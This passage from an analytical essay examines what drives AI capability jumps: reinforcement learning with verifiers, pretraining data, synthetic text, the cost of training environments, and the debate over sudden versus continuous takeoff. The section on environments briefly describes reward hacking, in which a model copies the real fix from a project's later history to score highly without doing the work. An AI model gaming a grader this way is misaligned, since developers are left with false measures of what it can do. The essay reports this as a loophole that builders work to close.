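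A third possibility is that stronger models can benefit from almost any training of this kind. Memory and a habit of writing code do not seem to explain every case. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random and other uninformative rewards helped Llama on two types of logic puzzle, although Llama almost never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo 2 checkpoint from mid-training changed more than an earlier one from pretraining, even though both trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. The difference must have come from what the model had learned before.

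Verifiers matter more than these experiments suggest. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, where memory could not help, while correct rewards greatly improved DeepSeek's Qwen2-Math-7B on those problems. The safer conclusion is that older tests exaggerate what a verifier contributes. Memorisation may also affect some of the evidence on the other side. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports signs of it in Qwen3-8B, a relative of the model that Zhang, Lu and colleagues used, so their base model may have looked more capable than it was.

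### Changing what the model learns first

None of these experiments controls what the base model had seen, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what went into Qwen or Llama. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, solved this by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem required a set number of arithmetic operations, and an attempt counted as correct only if every step was right.

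In their main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied RLVR to problems of different difficulty and allowed 128 attempts in testing.

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the work of Yue and colleagues.
- When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on problems harder than any in pretraining.
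- Training on problems that were either too familiar or far too hard gave no such improvement.

RLVR can therefore extend a model's abilities, but only a little beyond what it can already do. The two sides of the debate had mostly tested different ranges of difficulty. The studies that found no new abilities mostly used ordinary mathematics and programming, which are familiar to base models, while those that found new abilities used artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

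In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much of the pretraining text consisted of word problems in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. They included only the simplest of these problems. When they made up 0% or 0.1% of the text, RLVR could not teach the model to solve harder problems in that setting. At 1% it could, even for problems with 20 operations. This strongly supports the data view, though in a toy world with very small models.

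A third experiment divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RLVR. Using both beat RLVR alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mid-training with a little RLVR worked best on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while much harder problems needed more RLVR. Mid-training supplies the basic skills, and RLVR trains the model to combine them in new ways.

Full-sized models behave similarly. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that Llama responded badly to RLVR, jumping to final answers too early and repeating itself, while Qwen improved readily. After extra training on text rich in mathematics and reasoning, starting with a 200-billion-token stage, Llama improved under RLVR too. More of this mid-training generally made the same RLVR method work better. The algorithm had not changed, so by the swap test Llama's improvement came from data, specifically text for the model to imitate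 rather than a larger supply of checked problems.

### Which input arrived last

Almost every part of RLVR existed well before o1.

| Input | When it became available |
|---|---|
| The basic type of reinforcement learning | 1992 |
| PPO | 2017 |
| GSM8K and MATH, sets of thousands of problems with known answers | 2021 |
| Prompting models to write out their reasoning | 2022 |
| STaR | 2022 |
| GPT-4, as a trained but unreleased model | 2022 |
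| Rewards for correct intermediate steps | 2022–2023 |
| GRPO | 2024 |
| o1 | September 2024 |

STaR is the earlier method closest to RLVR. A model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, developers use automatic checks to keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. Unlike RLVR, it learns only from successes. Several other earlier ideas were more complex than the version that worked. One was process supervision, which rewards correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer. DeepSeek tried it and gave it up because individual steps are hard to define and check, and because a model learns to exploit a network that grades them. DeepSeek also tried an AlphaGo-style tree search, but text offers far more possible continuations than a Go board, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough network to evaluate them.

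Verifiers were not the last requirement to become available either. Checkable problems had been available since 2021, and R1 needed only about 26,000 math questions and a similar number of programming questions, which a large company could have collected years earlier. Morris's account is weakest here because he dates verifiers from their first successful use at scale rather than from when they became available.

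A capable base model better explains why reinforcement learning began to work, at least for open models. Small models failed where larger ones succeeded, and Llama needed training on extra text before RLVR would work. DeepSeek notes that its base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. If better pretraining was the missing input, data deserves much of the credit, but because of the text used in pretraining rather than the verifiers used in reinforcement learning.

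OpenAI's own history is harder to explain this way. GPT-4 had already finished training when ChatGPT appeared, nearly two years before o1, and it could solve many school-level problems. Even a 5% success rate would have produced both right and wrong answers in 56% of groups of 16 attempts, so a shortage of right answers could hardly have stopped the company from starting reinforcement learning on easier questions.

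Something else must have taken up at least part of those two years. One possible obstacle is the cost of generating so much text. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, its run produced about 27 billion tokens, which would have been very expensive with the models and software of 2022. Labs may also have needed time to find a recipe that stayed stable as answers grew longer, and to trust it enough to pay for a large run. DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months of o1's first release, so the remaining obstacles were apparently much easier to overcome once another company had shown that the method worked. That favours the idea view, if "idea" includes working out which of several known methods would succeed at scale.

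The limiting input can also change after the first success. As a model improves, it solves more of its training questions on every attempt and stops learning from them. In its run, NVIDIA filtered out questions that the model always or never solved. To continue, developers need new tasks that are hard but solvable and can be checked reliably, so the supply of verifiers may matter more for later progress than it did for the original jump.

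## Whether synthetic data and training environments can be made to order

Developers need harder training questions once their models can solve the existing ones, and more text once they have used most of the web. If developers can manufacture both, a shortage of data cannot delay a jump in capability for long. Money and compute would become the limits, because anyone with enough of them could have the missing data made. This claim can be tested on two products: synthetic text, which a model writes or rewrites for use in pretraining, and RL environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

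### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The same group revised the forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80% chance that developers would begin using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

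The first estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models can train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimate grew because researchers learned to get more out of existing text, so the size of a data source depends partly on ideas.

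The date also depends on how developers use the text. If they follow the Chinchilla rule, the stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. Many developers instead "overtrain", using more text per parameter than the rule recommends. Meta, for example, overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of ten. If developers overtrained by a factor of five, the text would last until 2027, and with a factor of 100 it would have run out in 2025.

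Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because a developer could keep the text fixed and enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could use up to a hundred times more compute before the gains level off. They thought progress beyond 2030 would need something new, and expected developers to find it because spending on the problem would rise as text became scarce. In 2024, though, they judged that synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow areas such as mathematics and programming.

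### Whether a model can add information

The obvious objection to synthetic data is that a model knows only what its training data contained, so its output can't contain anything more. Information theory has an exact version of this. If W is the world, D the human data and S the text that a model trained on D produces, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. No amount of rewriting can make S reveal more about the world than D did.

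The inequality holds only if nothing else enters the process, so it does not apply when the model's answers are checked. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of problems correctly. If a perfect check removes the wrong answers, the remaining training set is entirely right, which the model could not have achieved alone. Real checks make mistakes, and one that passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would leave a set that is 80% right. On harder problems, where the model is right only 2% of the time, the same check would leave a set that is only 16% right. A check that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for the hard ones that a developer most wants to add.

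The inequality also doesn't account for the work needed to use information. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so in this sense AlphaGo Zero's millions of games added no information. They were still valuable because search had turned the rules into examples that a network could learn from. Likewise, a mathematical proof adds no information to its axioms, but a model trained on proofs will do better than one trained on axioms.

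The order of the text can also matter. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase web documents, then joined all the versions of each document into one long text. Training on these texts gave slightly better results when the original came last. They suspect that a model learns more this way because working back from a simplified version to the detailed original is harder than the reverse.

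### Replacing human text or adding to it

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity worsened from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original articles. The models became only slightly worse when a random 10% of the originals was mixed into each round's training data.

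When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare facts disappear first. Even if each model copied the frequencies in its data perfectly, a fact that appears on average once in a data set of a given size would be missing from 37% of random samples of that size. Once it is gone, no later model can recover it, and after five generations about 73% of such facts would have vanished. Shumailov and colleagues also generated text by searching for likely continuations, which probably removed unusual wording faster than ordinary random sampling would have.

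But developers have no reason to throw away their human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on children's stories. Loss rose steadily when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. The growth of the data set explains only part of the difference, because models trained on a purely synthetic set that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

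They also proved a version of this for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data from the previous one. Every generation adds some error, and the total depends on how much the accumulated data dilutes it. The totals below are approximate multiples of the first model's error.

| Policy | Error added by generation i | Total after 10 | Total after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
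| Replace the data | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Replace it with a growing synthetic set | 1/i | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep everything | at most 1/i² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The last series never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, no matter how many terms are added. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) discusses the same bound. The bound rules out collapse, but it gives no reason to use synthetic data, since it doesn't guarantee a lower error than the human data alone would give. The linear model has no step that checks or improves the output.

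*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) also studies linear models, but its conclusion is more pessimistic. In its setup, the synthetic data contains a systematic error, so adding more doesn't average it out. The model's error then can't fall below a floor at least proportional to the square of the synthetic share, and more data stops helping unless that share shrinks towards zero. If the floor is proportional to the square, cutting the share from 30% to 10% lowers it about ninefold. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Keeping the human data protects against random errors in synthetic text, but developers have to filter out or correct systematic ones.

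The experiments also have limits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues' "real" text was synthetic. In their test on pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when they kept all the data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

### What rewritten text adds

Later experiments tested whether synthetic text improves a model, a higher bar than not damaging it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained over a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster. Training on invented textbooks alone was clearly worse, and mixtures containing them showed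 some of the patterns that model collapse theory predicts.

The five-to-tenfold gain was measured against unfiltered ordinary text, so rephrasing may have provided much of the benefit that a good filter would. The figure also leaves out the compute used for rephrasing. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token, and rewriting takes about 4M FLOP per token for a rewriter with M parameters. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter rewriter. For a 1-billion-parameter model with a third of its text rewritten, the rewriting takes about one and a half times as much compute as the training. Including that compute would reduce the gain to roughly two to four times, unless the developer reused the text for other models.

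*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts the compute used for rewriting and estimates the best share of rewritten text at each compute budget. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, the best share for predicting general text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. As the trained model grows, a small rewriter uses a smaller fraction of the total compute, falling to less than 2% in the largest run, which trained a 22-billion-parameter model.

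That run also tested whether a rewriter's ability limits the model trained on its output. The new model predicted 10 of 16 types of text better than the rewriter did, using a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Comparing it with a third model, trained only on natural text, shows where the benefit came from. The scores below are in bits per byte, a measure related to pretraining loss, and lower is better.

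| Type of text | Natural text only | 32% rewritten | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Scientific papers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
| Posts on Gab, a social network | 1.719 | 1.579 | 1.587 |
| Program code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Code alone accounts for a third of the average improvement, and the gain on Wikipedia is about 1%. The natural text was educational web pages with little code, while the model that rewrote it had trained on a lot of code. Much of the benefit therefore looks like distillation from data that the new model never saw.

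A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues largely removes this explanation. They used only 5 billion tokens of human text, trained a rewriter on it, and had the rewriter rewrite the same text for a new model of the same size. The only outside help was 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model, which taught the rewriter to follow instructions. Models trained on the human text alone began to get worse after about three passes. Models also trained on the rewrites beat the best run on human text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the training mix rose from 13% with a budget of three passes to 71% with a budget of 24. So a developer can use spare compute to make a better model without a new source of text, although the experiment's compute totals don't include training the rewriter.

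This stretches the human text by a less impressive amount. Kim and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with as much compute as they could use.

| Method, with 32 synthetic passages per document | Human text needed by the baseline to match it |
|---|---|
| Separate rephrased versions | 1.48 times as much |
| Rephrased versions joined into one long text | 1.64 times |
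| Original with explanations inserted between its parts | 1.80 times |

By 32 rephrasings per document, adding more separate rephrasings barely helped, while results with the long texts were still improving. The rewriter was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on far more text, so some of these gains may also come from distillation. The gains add to the 5.17-fold saving that some of the same researchers reported in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

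Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text a training run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so a 1.8-fold saving in text supports 3.2 times as much compute. That is about ten months of growth at the 4.1-fold annual rate cited earlier. If the 1.8-fold and 5.17-fold savings multiplied in full, they would support 87 times as much compute, or a little over three years of growth. That figure is optimistic, because the savings were measured on tiny models and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already assumes some repetition. On this evidence, rewriting postpones a shortage of text by a few years.

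Rewriting human text takes relatively little compute. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, the collection of 486 billion synthetic tokens from which Roberts and colleagues took their rewrites. By their compute formula, their small rewriter could process all 300 trillion tokens of human text for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/25,000 of the largest training run that the text could support. A larger rewriter would not help much, since *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports only marginal gains above 3 billion parameters. The BeyondWeb dataset beat an earlier synthetic collection by two to three percentage points through more careful choices about what to rewrite and how. The scarce input is therefore a good method for selecting and rewriting text, which is an idea about data.

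Distillation saves more compute when a stronger model already exists. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability and needed 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Someone must train the teacher first, so a company that trails the leader can use distillation to catch up with less compute, but the leader can distill only from its own earlier models.

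### What an environment contains and what it costs

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can score, and an industry now supplies them. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or a copy of an application. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually automatic. In one typical case, the model must fix a known bug in a software project, and the grader runs the project's tests. In another, the model works in an imitation of Excel and must produce a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference answer.

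Specialised start-ups build many of these training environments, as do AI companies' own staff and firms such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Software firms are natural partners because they know their products best. The first environments covered mathematics and programming, and demand is now growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

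| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |

OpenAI bought hundreds of the website copies to train its ChatGPT Agent, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering chips and AI. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost $6 million. OpenAI can reuse them for later models and feed records of earlier attempts into mid-training.

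Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for 500,000 to 5 million tasks at the usual prices if it all went on tasks. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. The figures are for different companies, but they suggest that environments cost a small fraction of what compute does.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that the fraction should rise. They assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that the computing is worth $15 per million tokens, which was the public price of xAI's Grok 4. One training run then uses

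64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

of compute per task, or $2,400 if the company uses the task in five runs. Spending $2,400 of compute on a $100 task would make little sense if a better task taught the model more. They therefore predicted in August 2025 that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from tasks that a program generates in bulk. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, and the conclusion depends heavily on the length of an attempt. At the 100,000 tokens they considered normal when they wrote, the lifetime compute is only $480. The prices that Barber and Denain later heard were mostly below the prediction.

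Companies that spend a twentieth of their computing budget on training environments could buy more, so money is not the main limit. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. One founder said that this alone held back the firm's revenue. A task also has to resist reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the work. In a programming task, for example, a model may look through the project's later history and copy the real fix. Builders need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

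Tasks must also be the right difficulty for the model being trained. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of attempts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success for the model to learn from. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a developer may discard the task for harder ones. Developers therefore need new tasks as models improve, and making them takes skilled people and time as well as money.

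### Broad ability or separate skills

How many environments a developer needs depends on how well the skills learned in each one transfer to other tasks. Optimists draw an analogy with pretraining. A model that learns to continue only news articles is of limited use, but one that learns to continue every kind of text has to learn general skills. Similarly, when a model practises on thousands of different tasks, learning to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes may be easier than learning a separate trick for each task. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that training on many checkable tasks makes models "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning'".

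The philosopher Toby Ord takes the opposite view in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). DeepMind hoped that a program trained on one Atari game would learn others faster, but training on one game usually got in the way of the next. Its Go program could not play even noughts and crosses. Ord expects reinforcement learning to give language models deep skill in the areas companies choose, but little elsewhere. Users kept discovering abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that nobody had aimed for, but he expects fewer such surprises from now on.

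The Atari and Go programs began with random networks, so they had no general knowledge for a new skill to build on. Language models have such knowledge, but the evidence is mixed on whether training them on one skill improves others. In *SPIRAL*, training on simple games improved one model's mathematics, and training on a single mathematics problem improved another model's physics and biology. But when progress accelerated on the usual mathematics and programming tests, it did not accelerate on the WeirdML V2 coding benchmark. The founder of a training-environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

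An experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue on artificial word problems may explain the mixed results. Reinforcement learning carried over to a new setting only if enough of the pretraining text had covered that setting. If full-sized models behave the same way, practice in one environment will help with related tasks that appear in the pretraining text, but a wide variety of environments cannot make up for gaps in that text. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one base model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment with equal compute, then evaluating them on kinds that none had practised. If the optimists are right, the copy trained on 1,000 kinds should do much better than the one trained on 10.

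### Ord's information argument

Ord bases his expectation of narrowness on an estimate that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can gain per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the next token provides about 11 bits. For most of training, the model can also use the context, and each token provides about 3 bits. As a rough check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. Dividing the storage by the number of tokens also gives about 3 bits per token.

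In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail grader, the model learns at most one bit from a whole attempt. As an example of long tasks, Ord uses software and research problems that take people about an hour and a half. METR tested OpenAI's o3 on these problems, and Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens per attempt.

| A million tokens of training | Most the model can learn |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 million bits |
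| RL on 100 answers of 10,000 tokens each | 100 bits |
| RL on one long task | 1 bit |

For the long task the ratio is 3 million to one, which Ord rounds to about a million. The bottom of his range would correspond to answers of a few hundred tokens. An attempt yields at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 2% success rate an attempt yields 0.14 bits on average, so the model would need seven attempts, or 7 million tokens, to gain one bit. At 99% an attempt yields 0.08 bits, so turning a fairly reliable system into a very reliable one takes many attempts.

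Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may not absorb everything pretraining offers. A grader could convey more than one bit by giving partial credit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. The bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a program works is useful to anyone who wants the program, while much of pretraining is spent learning the exact wording of hastily written comments.

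Beren Millidge, who at first accepted this kind of reasoning, builds on the last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). If the amount of information were all that mattered, reinforcement learning should hardly work, yet it can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps. Millidge argues that the few bits it provides all concern success at the task, while the far more numerous bits in pretraining mostly concern other things. As evidence, he notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it a signal at every token but still works less well than reinforcement learning. The comparison is slightly uneven, because reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, which imitation discards.

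Reinforcement learning's compute penalty slows progress over time only if the penalty grows. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute for the same lesson, each doubling of compute would still help as much as the last. But longer attempts make the penalty grow. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, as R1-Zero's roughly did for a while, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times as many steps.

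Millidge's reply does not refute Ord's main prediction. He agrees that so few bits can move a model only a short way from where pretraining left it, that the gains are uneven, and that the base model must already be strong. In his view, pretraining does not generalise far either, and only seems to because its text covers so much. Developers who want a model to learn a new skill therefore mid-train it on similar work before reinforcement learning. They need both text and environments for each new area, so they have to keep acquiring data.

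### Work that is expensive to check

The recipe works best where a program can score the result. In programming, unit tests can check that software runs correctly, but they don't measure how easy it is to maintain, which is why an experienced engineer would prefer some passing solutions to others. Business plans, essays and legal arguments may have no such test. Long projects are slow to score even when the result is clear. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman on training with month-long tasks: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

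Companies have two partial substitutes. One is to have a language model grade the work against a written list of criteria, which is cheap but passes on the grader's mistakes, as the majority answers in *R-Zero* did. The other is to train the model directly on good examples, which Barber and Denain report developers often do when such examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. This is a return to the older kind of data, in which people or stronger models supply the answers.

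AI systems that built their own environments could change this, since skilled labour is the main constraint. They already write much of the software, but the results are uneven. One researcher told Barber and Denain that everyone has AI throw together "a buggy website which isn't useful". Code is the easiest part to automate because the grader can come from outside the model. An AI can break a working program and use the program's existing tests to score the repair. The model in *Absolute Zero* did something similar with small puzzles.

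An AI can build a simulated workplace for training a model in office work or legal advice, but it also has to decide what counts as a good result. If its judgment is no better than that of the model being trained, more environments will mostly repeat the same errors. There is little public evidence from 2026 that AI-built environments have overcome this problem. Until they do, developers can use money and compute to create a great deal of practice in programming and mathematics, but much less in work whose quality only an expert can judge.

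## The case that a new idea could still cause the largest jump

People learn to judge a legal argument or manage a building project from a few dozen examples, without a program that scores thousands of their attempts. A machine that learned as efficiently would need far less of the synthetic text and far fewer of the training environments that developers now pay for. This comparison is the starting point for the argument that a new idea could cause a larger jump than any so far. The argument has four premises:

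1. People learn language and most skills from much less data than AI models use, so a much more data-efficient way of learning exists.
2. The difference lies mainly in how people learn, so researchers could discover a similar method and run it on computers.
3. Compute and data are already plentiful, so the method would be the last input to arrive.
4. Its first users could therefore gain at once what would otherwise take many years.

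### How much less data people need

A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, or roughly 130 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 110,000 times as many. Matching the child's use of data would mean halving the data requirement about 17 times.

The comparison overstates the gap, because the model also learns organic chemistry and a dozen programming languages. For grammar alone the gap is much smaller. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, entrants train models on no more than 100 million words, and the best models come fairly close to people at telling which of two sentences is grammatical. But even someone who read for two hours a day for fifty years would read only about 550 million words, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 20,000 times as much text.

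Children also learn through their senses. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as a very large text collection. But sight can't explain how children learn language from so few words, because children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently.

Another objection is that evolution did the pretraining, and that childhood is more like the short tuning stage at the end. The size of the genome limits how far this can be true. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or under 800 megabytes, while the brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections. That is far less than a thousandth of a bit per connection, so the genome could not store anything like a trained network. It could store a learning method, a rough starting layout and some built-in drives. This supports the second premise, because it means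 that researchers need to find something fairly compact. But 800 megabytes is still much longer than the program that trains a language model, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, so a good method could exist and still be very hard to discover.

### What better methods have saved so far

Until recently, developers had little reason to use less text. If the 5.17-fold and 1.8-fold savings from the recent experiments with limited text multiplied in full, they would give a 9.3-fold saving, or about three of the 17 halvings. The researchers mostly combined familiar techniques. Few people had worked on the problem before, so more savings of this kind may be easy to find. Even so, the remaining factor of about 12,000 is a lot to expect from familiar techniques.

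In video games, better methods have greatly reduced the data a program needs to learn. DeepMind's 2015 Atari player learned each game from 200 million frames, equivalent to 38 days of continuous play. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which learned from two hours of play per game and had a median score across 26 games slightly above the human level. It needed about 500 times less data, which means the requirement had halved about nine times in six years. This had little effect on AI as a whole, because an emulator can generate as much play as anyone wants at almost no cost.

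Language models could have a similar problem. If a new method made each token as useful as a thousand are now, then by the Chinchilla rule today's text would be enough for training runs that use a million times more compute, and nobody has the chips for them. So the fourth premise requires a method that saves compute as well as data.

The brain may be an example of that too, but the evidence is weaker. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would probably be enough to do what the brain does, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Over thirty years that comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, refers to current training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A method as good as the brain's might therefore need 100 times less compute, though the plausible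 range runs from no reduction to a factor of 10,000. The much larger reduction in data would matter most where examples are scarce and slow to produce, such as month-long projects that only an expert can judge.

### From the 2008 debate to Byrnes's forecast

In a 2008 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the human brain as evidence of how much a change in design can achieve. It is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same parts. Evolution made the changes within a few million years, without a fundamental redesign, and produced a species that builds cities and rockets. Yudkowsky inferred that a few improvements to an AI's design could also have enormous effects. He added that an AI could work on its own design, so each improvement would make the next one easier to find.

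Robin Hanson doubted there were enough such improvements. He pointed out that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together make it about a million times as effective, and he thought even this would not let one project overtake the world. He believed AI systems mostly lacked content, so he admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years typing in common-sense facts by hand.

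Language models have since supported part of each position, in a combination neither side had predicted. They needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected. But they got it by applying a general learning method to web text, and Cyc's hand-written facts played no important part.

Steven Byrnes predicts in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a method that works more like the brain will replace language models. He expects that it would not rely on training data for its abilities, so developers could skip the slow work of collecting and improving data. It would also need very little compute to go from random settings to human-level ability, so researchers could test changes much faster than they can now. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed that getting from the first impressive demonstration to a system far better than people at nearly everything might take between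 0 and 30 person-years of research, which a team of thirty could do within a year.

Such a small figure is plausible only if researchers can quickly get most of what a method has to offer. Byrnes describes two views. On the first view, people who take up a machine-learning problem soon come close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware. On the second, there are many separate improvements, worth orders of magnitude together, and finding them takes thousands of person-years. He thinks language models fit the first view better, because he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of ten since the transformer. He does not consider this very strong evidence.

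The mistaken scaling rule of 2020 is hard for the first school to explain because developers followed it for two years. Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required a series of expensive runs. Both explanations would support his forecast, since researchers could find such mistakes in days if a method were cheap to run.

If 10²⁴ FLOP or less is enough, however, many organisations have been able to afford the method for several years, and university groups could have tested smaller versions. Nobody has found it, which suggests that the idea is hard to find, that too few people are looking, or that the brain does more computing than Carlsmith estimated. Byrnes could reply, correctly, that most of the money and talent went to language models once they began to work, but neuroscientists and AI researchers have also looked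 for the brain's learning rules for decades.

### Christiano's case for continuous progress

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden leap. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will usually have built a slightly worse one. An important idea first appears in a weak form that barely competes with existing methods. If it shows promise, many people work on it and find better versions. Christiano still expected very fast progress. He predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year.

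He also answered the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so they were much worse at it than their brains allowed. Once that ability helped our ancestors survive, they improved at it quickly. But AI developers already select their systems for usefulness, so they are less likely to overlook a large and easy gain.

The ideas behind recent jumps mostly did have weaker forerunners.

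| Idea | Weaker version | Version that caused the change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, which lets a network weigh earlier words directly | 2014, as an addition to translation networks that read in sequence | 2017, the transformer |
| Training a network on the results of its own search | 2014, a network that imitated search in Atari games | 2017, AlphaGo Zero |
| Learning to reason from checked answers | 2022, STaR | 2024, o1 |

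EfficientZero also had predecessors. In the same two-hour test, the best median score rose from 14% of the human level in 2019 to 42% in 2020, and EfficientZero then reached 109%.

These cases support Christiano's premise but only part of his conclusion. AlphaGo Zero came three years after its forerunner, yet Go ratings rose by about 2,000 points in the last two of those years. A new method that starts out weak also doesn't improve the best available system until it overtakes the old method. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a new method starts 60 points behind but gains 10 points a month. The frontier keeps its old pace for almost seven months. Then the new method takes the lead, and the frontier rises at 120 points a year, more than eight times as fast. Capability is still continuous in the mathematical sense, but its growth rate changes abruptly.

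Byrnes could accept everything in the table. He and Christiano disagree mainly about how long it takes to turn a weak version of a new idea into a strong one, and so about whether other developers have time to copy it. The three ideas in the table took two or three years, which is much closer to what Christiano expects than to a few person-years of work. But training a transformer or a reasoning model took large amounts of compute and text, and Byrnes forecasts a method that would need neither.

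### Ideas that show their value only at scale

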